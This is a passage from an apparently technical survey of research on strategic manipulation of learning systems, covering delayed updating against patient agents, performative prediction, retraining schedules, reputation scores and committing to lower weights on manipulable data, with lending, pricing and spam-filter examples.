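The seller's search rule therefore has to allow for error. Suppose he knows that the buyer's value lies between $\ell$ and $u$. He sets $\varepsilon$ to a quarter of the gap and offers the midpoint $p$. If she buys, he raises the lower limit only to $p - \varepsilon$, and if she refuses, he reduces the upper limit only to $p + \varepsilon$. Each answer removes a quarter of the interval instead of half, so narrowing it from a width of 1 to 0.01 takes 17 questions instead of 7. With the required waits between questions, the search takes a little over 1,000 rounds at a discount factor of 0.9.

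The damage from a small lie depends on the problem. In strategic classification, a response within $\varepsilon$ of the best one changes the classifier's loss by at most $R\sqrt{2\varepsilon/\alpha}$, where $R$ limits the size of the features and $\alpha$ measures how steeply the cost of changing them rises. If $R$ and $\alpha$ are both 1, a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 0.01$ allows an error of up to about 0.14 in the loss, so the learner needs a tolerance far smaller than the error it can accept.

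In a security game, a defender divides guards among several targets, and an attacker picks one to attack. If two targets are almost equally attractive to the attacker, he can switch between them by sacrificing less than $\varepsilon$, and the switch may matter a great deal to the defender. Haghtalab and colleagues' algorithm deals with this by slightly reducing the protection of the target where an attack would hurt the defender least, so that the attacker clearly prefers it.

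### What the delay costs the learner

Regret measures how much a learner loses because she has to learn. It compares her total payoff with what the best single action would have earned, had she used it in every round against an agent who always gave a best response:

$$R(T) = \max_{x}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(u(x, \mathrm{br}_t(x)) - u(x_t, y_t)\big)\right]$$

Here $\mathrm{br}_t(x)$ is the agent's best response to $x$ in round $t$, with ties broken in the learner's favour. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average loss per round falls towards zero. The main theorem is that a $D$-delayed policy has no more regret against a patient agent than it has, in the worst case, against an agent who always responds within $\varepsilon$ of her best. This reduces a difficult strategic problem to the more familiar one of learning from slightly corrupted data.

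The simplest way to delay any learning algorithm is to run $D$ separate copies in rotation, so that each copy acts only once every $D$ rounds. This multiplies regret by up to $D$, since each copy learns only from its own rounds. Haghtalab and colleagues achieve lower regret in several problems by choosing more carefully what to try while feedback is delayed. The table omits constants in every row and logarithmic factors in the last two.

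| Problem | Regret with myopic agents | Regret with patient agents |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing by binary search, buyer's value fixed | $\log T$ | $\log T + T_\gamma \log T_\gamma$ |
| Pricing, buyer's value random in each round | $\sqrt{T}$ | $\sqrt{T} + T_\gamma$ |
| Strategic classification with $d$ features | $\sqrt{d}\,T^{3/4}$ | $T_\gamma^{1/4}\sqrt{d}\,T^{3/4}$ |

In both pricing problems, patience adds a fixed amount to regret, which matters less as $T$ grows. In classification, it multiplies regret by about 1.8 for a horizon of 10 rounds and 3.2 for a horizon of 100. These factors greatly increase the number of rounds the learner needs, because average regret falls slowly when total regret is of order $T^{3/4}$. Halving the average regret takes sixteen times as many rounds, and reaching the same average regret as with myopic agents takes about $T_\gamma$ times as many.

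The classification algorithm uses the simple rotation. With a million rounds, ten features, a horizon of 10, and $R$ and $\alpha$ both equal to 1, its formulas give a delay of 399 rounds. The learner then runs 399 separate classifiers, each learning from only about 2,500 rounds.

Haghtalab and colleagues justify having one long-lived agent with the example of a tutoring school that prepares many students for exams, and the broker is in much the same position. But their classification model assumes that only people who deserve a negative label change their features. The furniture scheme relies on creditworthy clients changing theirs, so this regret bound doesn't cover it. The general argument about delay still applies, because it makes no assumption about who manipulates or how.

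Low regret is also a limited achievement, for two reasons. First, regret is measured against an agent who best responds to the current rule, and that response can itself be gaming, as with the borrowed savings. Second, the benchmark is a single fixed action, so regret leaves out most of the tracking error. If furniture loans suddenly justified ten points, a lender with a 66-round delay would be ten points too low for 65 extra quarters. The accumulated error would be 650, compared with 45 under the one-point cap.

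The delay also has to be credible. If a buyer answers honestly because she expects a long wait, the seller would profit from using her answer at once, and a buyer who foresees this has no reason to be honest. Haghtalab and colleagues assume that the learner commits to the policy in advance, and they imagine a third party that withholds the information until the delay has passed. A lender could approximate this by having an outside firm hold recent loan records.

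### When the agent is as patient as the learner

All these results assume that the learner is more patient than the agent, in that the learner weights every round equally while the agent discounts later rounds. As the agent's discount factor approaches 1, the required delay grows without limit, and at 1 no delay works.

Better algorithms can't remove the problem in pricing when the buyer's value is fixed. Haghtalab and colleagues cite earlier results which imply that every seller has regret of at least the order of $\log\log T + T_\gamma$. If the buyer's horizon is a fixed fraction of the game, regret is proportional to $T$, and the average loss never disappears. Suppose a buyer with a value of 0.8 behaves in every round like a buyer with a value of 0.4. A seller who would learn to charge the second buyer 0.4 will also charge the first one 0.4. Waiting doesn't help the seller, because the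 buyer never stops pretending. The lower bound applies only to pricing, but the delay argument fails in the same way for classification.

This is a serious limitation for a lender. Managers and loan officers change jobs, while a large brokerage may operate for decades. A lender could make brokers less patient with short contracts, but a secure, profitable broker has the money for a long campaign.

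The learner may not know how patient the agent is. For pricing and security games, Haghtalab and colleagues run several copies of the search with delays of 2, 4, 8, 16 rounds and so on. Each copy keeps the range of values consistent with the answers it has received. The agent may have lied to copies with short delays, so when the ranges conflict, the learner uses those from copies with longer delays. The learner then doesn't have to guess the discount factor, but the effect of patience on regret becomes multiplicative in the security game. The classification algorithm still requires the discount factor as an input.

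### Delay when the agent also reports private information

Later work applies the same technique where the learner observes much less. In *Learning to Lead* (Wu, Zhong and Yang, 2025), the learner is a principal who observes only her own reward and the agent's report of its private type, not the agent's actions or rewards. A new type is drawn at random each round, and the agent may misreport it. The principal doesn't know the agent's discount factor and may not know how many rounds there will be.

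Wu and colleagues use a delay to make the agent approximately myopic, then learn from his reports. A series of tests, each similar to a binary search, narrows down how the agent's rewards depend on his type. The principal then chooses the mechanism with the highest optimistic estimate of her own rewards, subject to a cautious estimate of what the agent will be willing to do. Regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors.

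Wu and colleagues credit Zuo (2024) with regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ in a simpler problem of online contract design, where the contract is linear and there are only two possible outcomes. For more general contracts, they cite algorithms with regret of order $T^{1-\delta}$, where $\delta$ is a small constant that depends on how complex the contracts are, and a matching lower bound. They attribute their own better rate to the extra information in the agent's reports. Delay is more valuable here than in the pricing problem because these reports are easy to falsify, and the principal could not safely use them without some way to discourage lies.

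### Subsidies for people who pretend to need them

A system can also slow down a manipulator by judging people on what they do over time instead of what they declare. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (Araldo, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches for a regulator who pays people to travel in less polluting ways. The regulator pays little or nothing to people who already like cycling and more to those who need more persuasion, so a keen cyclist may pretend to be a reluctant one.

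Under what Araldo and colleagues call instantaneous elicitation, the regulator accepts whatever profile the traveller declares, so the cyclist gets the higher subsidy immediately and keeps travelling as she likes. Under realistic elicitation, the regulator infers her profile from her past choices and sets each new subsidy accordingly. To look like a reluctant cyclist, she has to cycle less than she would like, and she loses the pleasure and the subsidy of each ride she skips.

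Her advantage from pretending is what she gains from better subsidies minus what she loses by acting against her preferences. Let $C$ be the smallest such loss per round, $R$ the difference in her expected benefit between the highest and the lowest subsidy, and $I$ a measure of how clearly a single choice distinguishes the false profile from the true one. Araldo and colleagues prove that pretending cannot pay in any round $t$ for which

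$$t < 1 + \frac{2}{I}\left(\frac{C}{R}\right)^2$$

With invented values of $C/R = 0.3$ and $I = 0.01$, the guarantee covers the first 18 rounds. If each choice were four times as informative, it would cover only the first five. A regulator who learns slowly is harder to manipulate because the false profile takes longer to influence them. This agrees with the argument for delay, although here learning is slow because the evidence is noisy, not because a rule delays its use.

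The simulation uses data on how people travel in London to fit three profiles, which lean towards cycling, public transport and the car. The best cycling subsidies for these profiles are £0, £0.10 and £0.90 respectively. Under realistic elicitation, the keen cyclist did better by being honest than by misrepresenting her preferences. Under instantaneous elicitation, she did better by misrepresenting them.

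This supports the idea that slow learning deters manipulation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of speed. Under the instantaneous model the cyclist doesn't have to act out her false profile, so her cost of manipulation is zero by assumption. A cleaner test would make her act it out in both cases and vary only how quickly the regulator responds. The model also has her choose one profile at the start and stick to it, which rules out a traveller who pretends for a month and then enjoys the subsidy. The printed parameters are also puzzling, because they give the public transport and car profiles a stronger preference for the bike than the cycling profile has, which is the reverse of the order the theory assumes.

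### When the lie pays first

In all the cases so far, the manipulator makes a sacrifice now and profits later. Many sellers face the opposite order, because a false description brings in a sale today and harms their reputation afterwards. Arcaklioglu and Eksin (2026), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, model this with a seller of refurbished phones who has a public honesty score $r$ between 0 and 1. After each phone, the score changes by the rule

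$$r_{t+1} = (1-\rho)\,r_t + \rho\,\lambda_t$$

Here $\lambda_t$ is 1 if the seller described a bad phone as bad, and 0 if someone caught her describing a bad phone as good. Otherwise it equals $r_t$, so the score doesn't change. Because the update is an average with a small weight on new data, no single report can move the score by more than $\rho$, which is 0.05 in most of the simulations.

An undetected lie leaves no trace, so the score overstates the seller's honesty. Let $q$ be the chance that someone detects a lie, and $u$ the share of bad phones that she describes as good. Honest reports push the score up by $\rho(1-r)$ and detected lies pull it down by $\rho r$. On average the two cancel when

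$$(1-u)(1-r) = u\,q\,r$$

The step size $\rho$ appears on both sides and cancels, so a slower score settles at the same level as a faster one.

In the main example, 30% of phones are good and the chance of detection is also 30%. The seller's best long-run policy is to lie about half of the bad phones, which keeps her score at 0.769 although her real honesty rate is 0.5. She then advertises 65% of her phones as good and buyers take 65% of those, so she makes 0.4225 sales per period. This is 41% more than the 0.300 she would make by always being honest or always lying. An always honest seller sells only the good phones, while a seller who always lies sees her score fall to zero, so buyers trust her less.

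Slowness does limit one kind of manipulation, in which a seller builds up her score through a period of honesty and then uses it up with a run of lies. Arcaklioglu and Eksin prove that, as $\rho$ approaches zero, no policy earns more in the long run than holding the score at the best single level. For a fixed $\rho$, the possible extra gain is at most proportional to $\rho$. In simulations with $\rho = 0.05$, a simple rule of lying whenever the score is above a cut-off came within 0.2% of the best policy they could compute. But the result depends on steady demand. When demand rose and fell by half over a season of 200 periods, a seller who built up her score before the peak and used it up during the peak earned 5.4% more than one with a constant cut-off.

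The seller's steady gain comes from undetected lies. It falls from 0.253 sales per period when the chance of detection is 10% to 0.067 at 50%, and to zero when the platform detects every lie. It also disappears if buyers know the detection rate and correct the score for it. A platform would therefore reduce this gain more by inspecting more phones, or by publishing how many lies it misses, than by changing how fast the score updates.

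A slower score can even make matters worse. When $\rho = 0.05$, a seller who starts at 0.95 and lets her score fall to 0.769 makes about seven extra sales while it falls. This one-off gain is inversely proportional to $\rho$. If the score moved five times as slowly, buyers would trust her old record for longer and she would make about 35 extra sales.

Arcaklioglu and Eksin assume that the seller doesn't discount the future, and leave the impatient seller for later work. A rough calculation with their numbers suggests that slowing the score hardly changes how a patient seller weighs a lie, but removes most of the little deterrence there was for an impatient one. When an honest seller with a perfect score tells one lie, she gains a sale today. If she is patient, she can expect the damage to her score to lose her just under 0.3 of a sale in later periods. With a discount factor of 0.9, that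 loss is worth about 0.07 of a sale today if $\rho = 0.05$, and about 0.02 if $\rho = 0.01$.

This is consistent with the theorem of Haghtalab and colleagues, which shows only that delay pushes an agent towards her best response in the current round. That response is honest for the buyer who was tempted to refuse a good price, but the phone seller does best in the current round by lying about every bad phone, because the lies bring in sales straight away.

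## Retraining speed and who adapts to whom

Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that the side that changes more slowly leads, and the faster side adapts to it. Delay is one case of this pattern. They also find that a learner can do better by following, which counts against slowing every model down.

### The slower side leads

In the standard game, the lender always leads and applicants respond immediately. Zrnic and colleagues let both sides learn over time. The lender chooses a model $\theta$, and $\mu$ summarises how the applicants as a group have changed their features. Each side's loss depends on both $\theta$ and $\mu$. The applicants reconsider their behaviour on a fixed timetable. The lender knows this timetable and decides whether to update more slowly than they do ("proactive", in the paper's terms) or faster ("reactive").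 An epoch is the time between two updates by the slower side, and the faster side updates $\tau$ times in each epoch.

The running example is a spam filter. If a filter stays in place for months, spammers do best by writing emails that get past it. But if the provider retrains every couple of hours and the spammers change their emails once a week, nearly all of the week's emails go through filters trained on those same emails. The spammers then do best by writing whatever emails lead to the most lenient filter.

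Who adapts to whom depends only on relative speed. A lender that retrains every quarter is slower than an applicant who can borrow a cousin's savings within a week, but faster than a brokerage that rethinks its business once a year. With the same model, the lender can lead the applicant, who adapts to it, and follow the brokerage. A drift limit makes the lender lead more often, which protects it against the brokerage but gives the applicant a steadier target.

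The lender's task also depends on its speed. A slow lender wants the model that performs best after applicants have adapted, but doesn't know how they will adapt. In the method that Zrnic and colleagues analyse, the lender deploys a slightly altered version of its model, waits for the response, measures its loss, and uses the result to decide in which direction to change the model. If the loss after the response is a convex function of the model, the lender's regret over $T$ epochs is at most on the order of $\sqrt{d}\,T^{3/4}$ for a model with $d$ parameters, plus a term for how far applicants still are from their best response, which disappears as $\tau$ grows. If applicants improve their behaviour in small steps and start each epoch where they ended the previous one, a fixed number of steps per epoch can be enough.

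A fast lender refits until its model is the best one for the current data, before the applicants move again. If the applicants learn well enough for their average regret to approach zero, both sides' average losses approach what they would be if the applicants led. This result holds in the limit and gives no rate of convergence. A fast lender needs only ordinary retraining, whereas a slow one has to experiment on its applicants to get the full benefit of leading.

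### Why both sides can prefer a fast learner

In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, moving second never hurts, because the second player knows what the first has done. Strategic classification is usually not zero-sum, so Zrnic and colleagues analyse two standard learning problems.

The first is linear regression. Take one feature with a variance of 1, and suppose that each unit of it really raises the outcome by 1. All applicants inflate the feature by the same amount $\mu$, which can't exceed a budget $B$ and costs them nothing within it. The best weight for the lender to put on the feature is then $1/(1+\mu^2)$, and the inflation raises the applicants' predicted outcome by

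$$\frac{\mu}{1+\mu^2}$$

This is largest when $\mu = 1$. With a fast lender, the applicants stop at 1 even if they could go further, because more inflation would make the lender cut the weight too much. With a slow lender, the weight is already fixed when the applicants choose, so they inflate by the full $B$. The lender expects this and sets the weight at $1/(1+B^2)$. The table, calculated from the paper's formulas, shows the applicants' gain and the lender's loss above the unavoidable loss from random error.

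| Budget $B$ | Lender's extra loss, slow lender | Applicants' gain, slow lender | Lender's extra loss, fast lender | Applicants' gain, fast lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Speed makes no difference up to a budget of 1. Above that, both sides do strictly better when the lender is fast.

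The second problem is logistic regression, where only applicants who deserve rejection change their features. Zrnic and colleagues prove that neither side does worse when the applicants lead, and their simulations show that both can do better. In the main simulation, the single feature was centred on 2 for deserving applicants and −2 for the others. With a budget of 2, both sides did clearly better with a fast lender when 10% or 50% of applicants were deserving. When 90% were deserving, or when the budget was 1, long-run losses were the same whichever side led.

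A second set of simulations used two features and replaced the budget with a manipulation penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\mu\|^2$. At $\lambda = 1$, both sides again did better when the applicants led. The advantage shrank as $\lambda$ and the share of deserving applicants increased, and disappeared when $\lambda = 20$ and 90% of applicants were deserving.

### Where the case for speed breaks down

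These examples show that a drift limit can hurt everyone, but they rest on several conditions that a lender may not meet.

Fast retraining helps only if the applicants act as a group. A single applicant has too little influence to gain from holding back, however fast the lender retrains. If every applicant reasons this way, they all inflate by $B$, and a fast lender ends up with the same low weight as a slow one. Acting as a group therefore requires an organisation that can restrain its members, such as a large broker.

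The linear example also depends on the regression having no constant term. Everyone inflates by the same amount, so a lender could use a constant to subtract the inflation, and the order of play would no longer matter. The lender who raised the savings cut-off from €5,000 to €7,000 did much the same thing. In the logistic problem, a constant can't undo the manipulation so easily because only some applicants change their data, but the simulated classifiers had no constant either.

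For the broker's furniture loans, the most important condition is the kind of manipulation that is possible. In both problems, manipulation can only weaken the evidence that separates good applicants from bad ones, because either everyone shifts equally, as in the linear model, or only undeserving applicants shift, as in the logistic model. The broker instead shifts her best clients, which creates a link that didn't exist before. A fast lender would adopt that false link at the next retraining, so following is a mistake when the leader can fabricate evidence.

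Zrnic and colleagues cite a case of this sort, which Möhlmann and Zalmanson described in 2017. Drivers for a ride-sharing platform sometimes agreed to switch off their apps together. The pricing algorithm detected a shortage and raised fares, and the drivers then went back online to earn the higher fares. A limit on how fast fares could rise would have made this less profitable, but it would also have slowed the response to real shortages.

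The simulations ran for 50,000 epochs, and the faster side updated 100 or 200 times in each. A slow lender that retrains quarterly would take 12,500 years to complete that many epochs. Well before the end of the runs, both sides generally preferred the applicants to lead, but no real lending market stays the same long enough to reach the limits that the theorems describe.

Applicants might also change how quickly they adapt. If both sides want to lead, each has a reason to move more slowly than the other, and Zrnic and colleagues note that this might prevent any interaction.

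### When repeated retraining settles

A lender that refits its model after each response does not deliberately lead or follow. The theory of performative prediction covers whether such a lender ever reaches a stable model, meaning one that would not change if refitted on the data that results from its use.

Economists asked the same question about public forecasts in the 1950s. Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, answered it in 1954, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount. Suppose a forecast changes the outcome it predicts, and both lie between 0 and 1. If the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, at least one forecast will come true after publication. But a forecaster who keeps correcting her forecasts won't necessarily find one that does.

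Perdomo and colleagues give a condition under which retraining does find a stable model. It uses three quantities. The sensitivity $\epsilon$ limits how much the data move when the model moves. The smoothness $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes, including when the data change. The strong convexity $\gamma$ measures how sharply the loss rises as the model moves away from the best fit. If $\epsilon < \gamma/\beta$, there is exactly one stable model $\theta_{PS}$, and after $k$ retrainings

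$$\|\theta_k - \theta_{PS}\| \le \left(\frac{\epsilon\beta}{\gamma}\right)^k \|\theta_0 - \theta_{PS}\|$$

This holds because each retraining multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most $\epsilon\beta/\gamma$. Ten retrainings remove at least 99.9% of the initial distance when that ratio is 0.5, but might remove only 65% when it is 0.9.

Retraining can fail to converge if any of the assumptions is false. In one example, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least ½ and 1 if it is lower, so the forecaster alternates between 0 and 1 for ever. Perdomo and colleagues also show that, without strong convexity, retraining can alternate in this way even if the data are barely sensitive to the model.

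A drift limit can stop some of these oscillations. Suppose the current model gives $\theta$ points for a feature, and people react so that the new fit gives $10 - 1.5\theta$. The stable value is 4. Starting from 0, full retraining gives 10, then −5, then 17.5, and the swings keep growing. If the lender instead averages 25% of the new fit with 75% of the old model, the value goes to 2.5, 3.4 and 3.8, and settles at 4. A cap of one point per update would prevent large swings but usually leave small ones, because it has no effect when the new fit is within a point of the current model.

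Averaging doesn't help when people's reactions reinforce the model. If the next fit is $10 + 1.5\theta$, the points keep rising, and averaging only slows the rise. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, prove that once $\epsilon$ reaches $\gamma/\beta$, on some problems gradual updating fails whatever step sizes the learner chooses.

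Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a simulated lender, using records of 18,357 people from a public credit dataset. Applicants could change three of ten features, which were the share of available credit they used, their number of open credit lines, and their number of property loans. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants reacted weakly, but did not settle when they reacted strongly. The theorem's condition held only at a sensitivity of 0.01, but retraining also settled at some higher values, so the condition is probably too cautious for many real lenders. A lender can make the condition easier to satisfy by penalising large weights, as the researchers did.

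A stable model can still provoke gaming. It is the best fit to data that include that gaming, and another model might provoke less. Perdomo and colleagues show that the distance between a stable model and the best one is at most $2L_z\epsilon/\gamma$, where $L_z$ limits how fast the loss changes with the data. A lender can check whether its model is stable by refitting it on current data, but this doesn't establish whether the model is the best one, because the data don't show how people would react to other models.

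### People who react to old models

The basic theory leaves out memory, but applicants may follow advice that was written for last year's model, and habits take time to change. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let each round's data depend on the previous round's data as well as on the current model. With $\epsilon$ now limiting both kinds of influence, retraining settles if

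$$\epsilon\left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\gamma}\right) < 1$$

When $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are equal, $\epsilon$ must be below ½ instead of below 1. Brown and colleagues show with an example that the stricter condition is necessary. In their example, with $\epsilon = 0.6$, each change to the model is 20% larger than the last, although retraining would settle if people had no memory.

An institution could wait for people to catch up before it retrains. Brown and colleagues analyse a version of this in which the institution keeps the same model until the data have almost stopped moving. This also converges under similar conditions, but the known bound on the number of rounds is larger. In the example with $\epsilon = 0.6$, waiting doesn't help, because the whole effect of the last change has built up by the time the data settle, and each retraining then moves the model 50% further than the one before.

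Brown and colleagues simulated three equal groups of applicants. One reacted to the current model, one to the previous model and one to the model before that. They compared retraining every round with retraining every third round, by which time all the groups had caught up. Waiting required fewer retrainings at the two lower sensitivities they tried, 1 and 25, but retraining every round took less time at every setting. At the highest sensitivity, 75, waiting also made accuracy improve much more slowly.

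The best-informed group benefited from its head start under both rules. At a sensitivity of 25, over the first ten rounds, it received 2.37% more favourable predictions than the slowest group when the lender retrained every round, and 2.09% more when the lender waited. Brown and colleagues see no clear advantage for either rule in such a small difference, so the main reason to wait here is that it saves work.

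### Deploying every update or waiting

Most lenders can update a model privately before using it for decisions, and applicants react only when the lender deploys the update. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compare two deployment schedules. Under greedy deployment, the learner collects one data point, adjusts the model slightly and deploys it at once. Under lazy deployment, the learner makes many private adjustments between deployments. The number of data points collected before the next deployment grows in proportion to $k^\alpha$, where $k$ counts the deployments so far and $\alpha$ is a positive number that the learner chooses.

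Both schedules reach the stable model when $\epsilon < \gamma/\beta$. To reduce the expected squared distance from it to $\delta$, greedy deployment needs on the order of $1/\delta$ data points and the same number of deployments. Lazy deployment needs about $1/\delta^{1/\alpha}$ deployments and $1/\delta^{1+1/\alpha}$ data points, ignoring a small correction to the second exponent. The table gives these orders of magnitude for $\delta = 0.0001$, ignoring constants.

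| Schedule | Deployments | Data points |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Lazy, $\alpha = 1$ | 10,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Lazy, $\alpha = 2$ | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Lazy, $\alpha = 4$ | 10 | 100,000 |

Lazy deployment can avoid an enormous number of model changes, and a long schedule needs less data than a short one. For a lender with plenty of records, deploying fewer models may matter more than the extra data required. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that every new model also burdens the people who have to adapt to it.

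The better schedule depends on how strongly people react. Greedy deployment slows as $\gamma - \epsilon\beta$ approaches zero, which happens when reactions are almost strong enough to prevent convergence. Lazy deployment avoids this problem in its private updates because the data distribution doesn't change until the next deployment. In simulations of estimating an average that depended on the published estimate, greedy deployment did better with weak reactions and lazy deployment with strong ones.

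The simulated lender gave the same result. Its convergence threshold was a sensitivity of about 0.01. At a sensitivity of 0.001, greedy deployment was preferable. At 100, far beyond the range the theorem covers, lazy deployment came much closer to the stable model, and longer intervals between deployments brought it closer still.

This gives a lender a reason to deploy less often even when there are no patient manipulators. But it doesn't show that lazy deployment deters them, because the simulated applicants react to the model in use and never try to influence a later one.

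### When the institution does the steering

The institution can be the target of manipulation, but it can also use its model to change people so that its predictions come true more often. For example, when a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a video, it shows the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate this from ordinary learning. Let $\phi$ be the current model, $\theta$ a proposed replacement, and $\text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi))$ the average loss of the new model on data that the current one produces. The loss of the new model after deployment is then

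$$\text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta)) = \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi)) + \big[\text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta)) - \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi))\big]$$

The first term on the right measures learning, or how well the new model fits people as they are. The bracket measures steering, or how much the loss changes because the new model changes people. An institution can reduce its loss either way, and which one it used can't be identified from the total alone. Performative power is how much a platform can steer its participants through its predictions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner connect the idea to antitrust investigations, which examine how much control a firm has over its users.

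*On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues, 2025) calculates what a learner does when it takes into account its own influence on a binary outcome, such as whether a drug works for a patient. A number $\alpha$ between −1 and 1 (unrelated to the $\alpha$ of lazy deployment) measures how strongly a forecast changes the outcome. It is positive when forecasts are self-fulfilling, as with the placebo effect, and negative when they are self-defeating, as when drivers crowd onto a road forecast to be clear.

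If the forecast is $f$ and the true success rate turns out to be $q$, the expected squared error is

$$(f - q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The second term is the uncertainty of the outcome, which is highest when the success rate is 50% and zero when it is 0% or 100%. Any learner can reduce the first term, but only a learner that can influence the outcome can reduce the second, by pushing the success rate towards 0% or 100%.

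Suppose the success rate would be 70% if the forecast had no influence on it. The table applies the formulas of Tsoy and colleagues to a single forecast that people adapt to before the learner measures its error. A naive learner forecasts the 70% it has observed, while a steering learner minimises its error knowing fully how people will respond.

| Influence $\alpha$ | Naive forecast and result | Naive error | Steering forecast and result | Steering error |
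|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 70%, then 70% | 0.210 | 100%, then 82% | 0.180 |
| 0.2 | 70%, then 70% | 0.210 | 76.7%, then 71.3% | 0.207 |
| −0.2 | 70%, then 62% | 0.242 | 61.4%, then 63.7% | 0.232 |

At $\alpha = 0.4$, the learner falsely forecasts certain success and gets a lower error than it would with the honest forecast. This also raises the success rate by 12 percentage points, which might be welcome for a drug. But the same incentive would apply to a forecast of failure, because the learner gains from making outcomes predictable, whether good or bad.

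When forecasts are self-defeating, the steering learner moves the outcome less than the naive one in this single-forecast case. Tsoy and colleagues find that, over longer periods, steering can have larger side effects than naive forecasting if people respond positively, or if they respond negatively but strongly and the learner updates the model rapidly.

### What a drift limit does to steering

Tsoy and colleagues don't test a drift limit, but their model is simple enough to calculate the effect of one. Suppose the learner with $\alpha = 0.4$ may raise its forecast by at most five percentage points per update, and the success rate depends only on the latest forecast. The first forecast is 75% instead of 100%, and the success rate rises to 72% instead of 82%. But each further increase reduces the learner's error, so it keeps raising its forecast and reaches 100% after six updates. The cap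 delays the steering but doesn't remove the incentive for it. The delay is useful if a regulator is watching, since quarterly updates would give it a year and a half to notice and object.

Forcing an institution to wait between updates can create an incentive to steer where there was none, because it gives people time to adapt before the institution measures its error. Tsoy and colleagues also consider a learner that updates so quickly that it measures its error before people have adapted. If this learner optimises only its current forecast, it gains nothing by steering and gives the honest forecast of 70%, even when $\alpha$ is 0.4. The learner in the table forecasts 100% because people adapt before it measures its error.

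Rapid updating removes that reason only for a short-sighted learner. With two forecasts to make and a discount factor of 0.9, the rapid learner would first forecast 78.4% and accept a larger error at first. This would move the success rate to 73.4%, where the second forecast is easier to get right. The broker makes the same kind of sacrifice when she pays for furniture loans.

Checking forecasts against results would detect this steering more directly than limiting how fast the forecasts change. If the learner forecasts 100% and the success rate turns out to be 82%, the forecast was too high. When forecasts are self-fulfilling, a learner that has to be accurate on average can do no better than forecast 70%, which leaves the success rate unchanged. But requiring accuracy doesn't prevent influence when forecasts are self-defeating. At $\alpha = -0.2$, the only accurate forecast is 63.3%, and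 it is accurate because publishing it lowers the success rate from 70% to 63.3%.

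## Committing to rely less on data that can be manipulated

A drift limit controls how quickly a lender moves towards the rule that best fits its latest data. The lender can instead choose a rule that already allows for manipulation, and keep it even when a different one seems to fit new data better. Such a rule gives easily faked features less weight than an ordinary statistical fit would. Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, work out how much less in a simple model, and a field experiment in Kenya tried a related method.

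### Good applicants and good gamers

In the model, each applicant has a natural action $\eta$, which is what she would show the lender if nothing depended on it, and a gaming ability $g$, which measures how readily she changes it for a reward. The lender wants to know $\eta$ but sees only the action she takes, $x$. It predicts $\eta$ with a linear rule, $\beta x + \beta_0$, where $\beta$ is the weight on the data and $\beta_0$ is a constant. Applicants want a high prediction, and they exaggerate in proportion to the weight:

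$$x = \eta + m\beta g$$

Here $m$ measures how easy the data are to manipulate in general. Applicants behave this way if the cost of exaggerating rises with the square of the exaggeration. The lender's loss is its average squared error, $\mathbb{E}[(\beta x + \beta_0 - \eta)^2]$.

Suppose $\eta$ is the savings an applicant normally holds, and $g$ reflects how much money her cousins can lend her. When she shows the lender €5,000, she may be a careful saver or she may have generous cousins. If everyone's cousins were equally generous, the lender could subtract the same amount from every balance and lose no information. The lender loses information because applicants differ in gaming ability, and putting more weight on the balance increases the loss because it gives applicants more reason to use whatever ability they have.

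Frankel and Kartik split the loss into two parts. Information loss is the error that would remain if the lender made the best linear use of the data it received. Misallocation loss is the extra error from falling short of that best use. Refitting the rule removes misallocation loss but is not designed to reduce information loss.

### Why the best weight is below the refitted one

Take the case where $m = 1$, natural action and gaming ability each have a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. If the lender always sets the constant correctly, its loss is

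$$L(\beta) = (1-\beta)^2 + \beta^4$$

The first term is the error from understating real differences between applicants. The second is the error from gaming, which changes $x$ by $\beta g$ and therefore the prediction by $\beta^2 g$.

A naive lender collects data before applicants have a reason to manipulate it, and finds that the best weight is 1. Once it deploys that rule and applicants respond, its loss is 1, the same as if it ignored the data and gave everyone the same prediction. If it refits on data produced under a weight of $\beta$, the best weight is $1/(1+\beta^2)$. Repeated refitting settles at 0.68, where the new fit equals the old one and the loss is 0.318. However, a lower weight of 0.59 minimises $L$, with a loss of 0.289.

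Frankel and Kartik explain the gap with an argument about small changes, similar to the one for Bonatti and Cisternas's slightly slower rating. At 0.68 the lender is making the best use of its data, so a small cut in the weight adds almost no misallocation loss. The same cut immediately reduces gaming, which makes the data more informative. In this example, an applicant whose gaming ability is one standard deviation above average can add 0.47 to her prediction when the weight is 0.68. Cutting the weight by 14%, to 0.59, reduces that amount by a quarter, to 0.35.

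The table, calculated from the paper's loss formula, varies only how easy the data are to manipulate. A lender that ignored the data would have a loss of 1 in every row.

| Manipulability $m$ | Refitted weight | Best committed weight | Loss, naive weight of 1 | Loss, refitted weight | Loss, committed weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
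| 3 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 9 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

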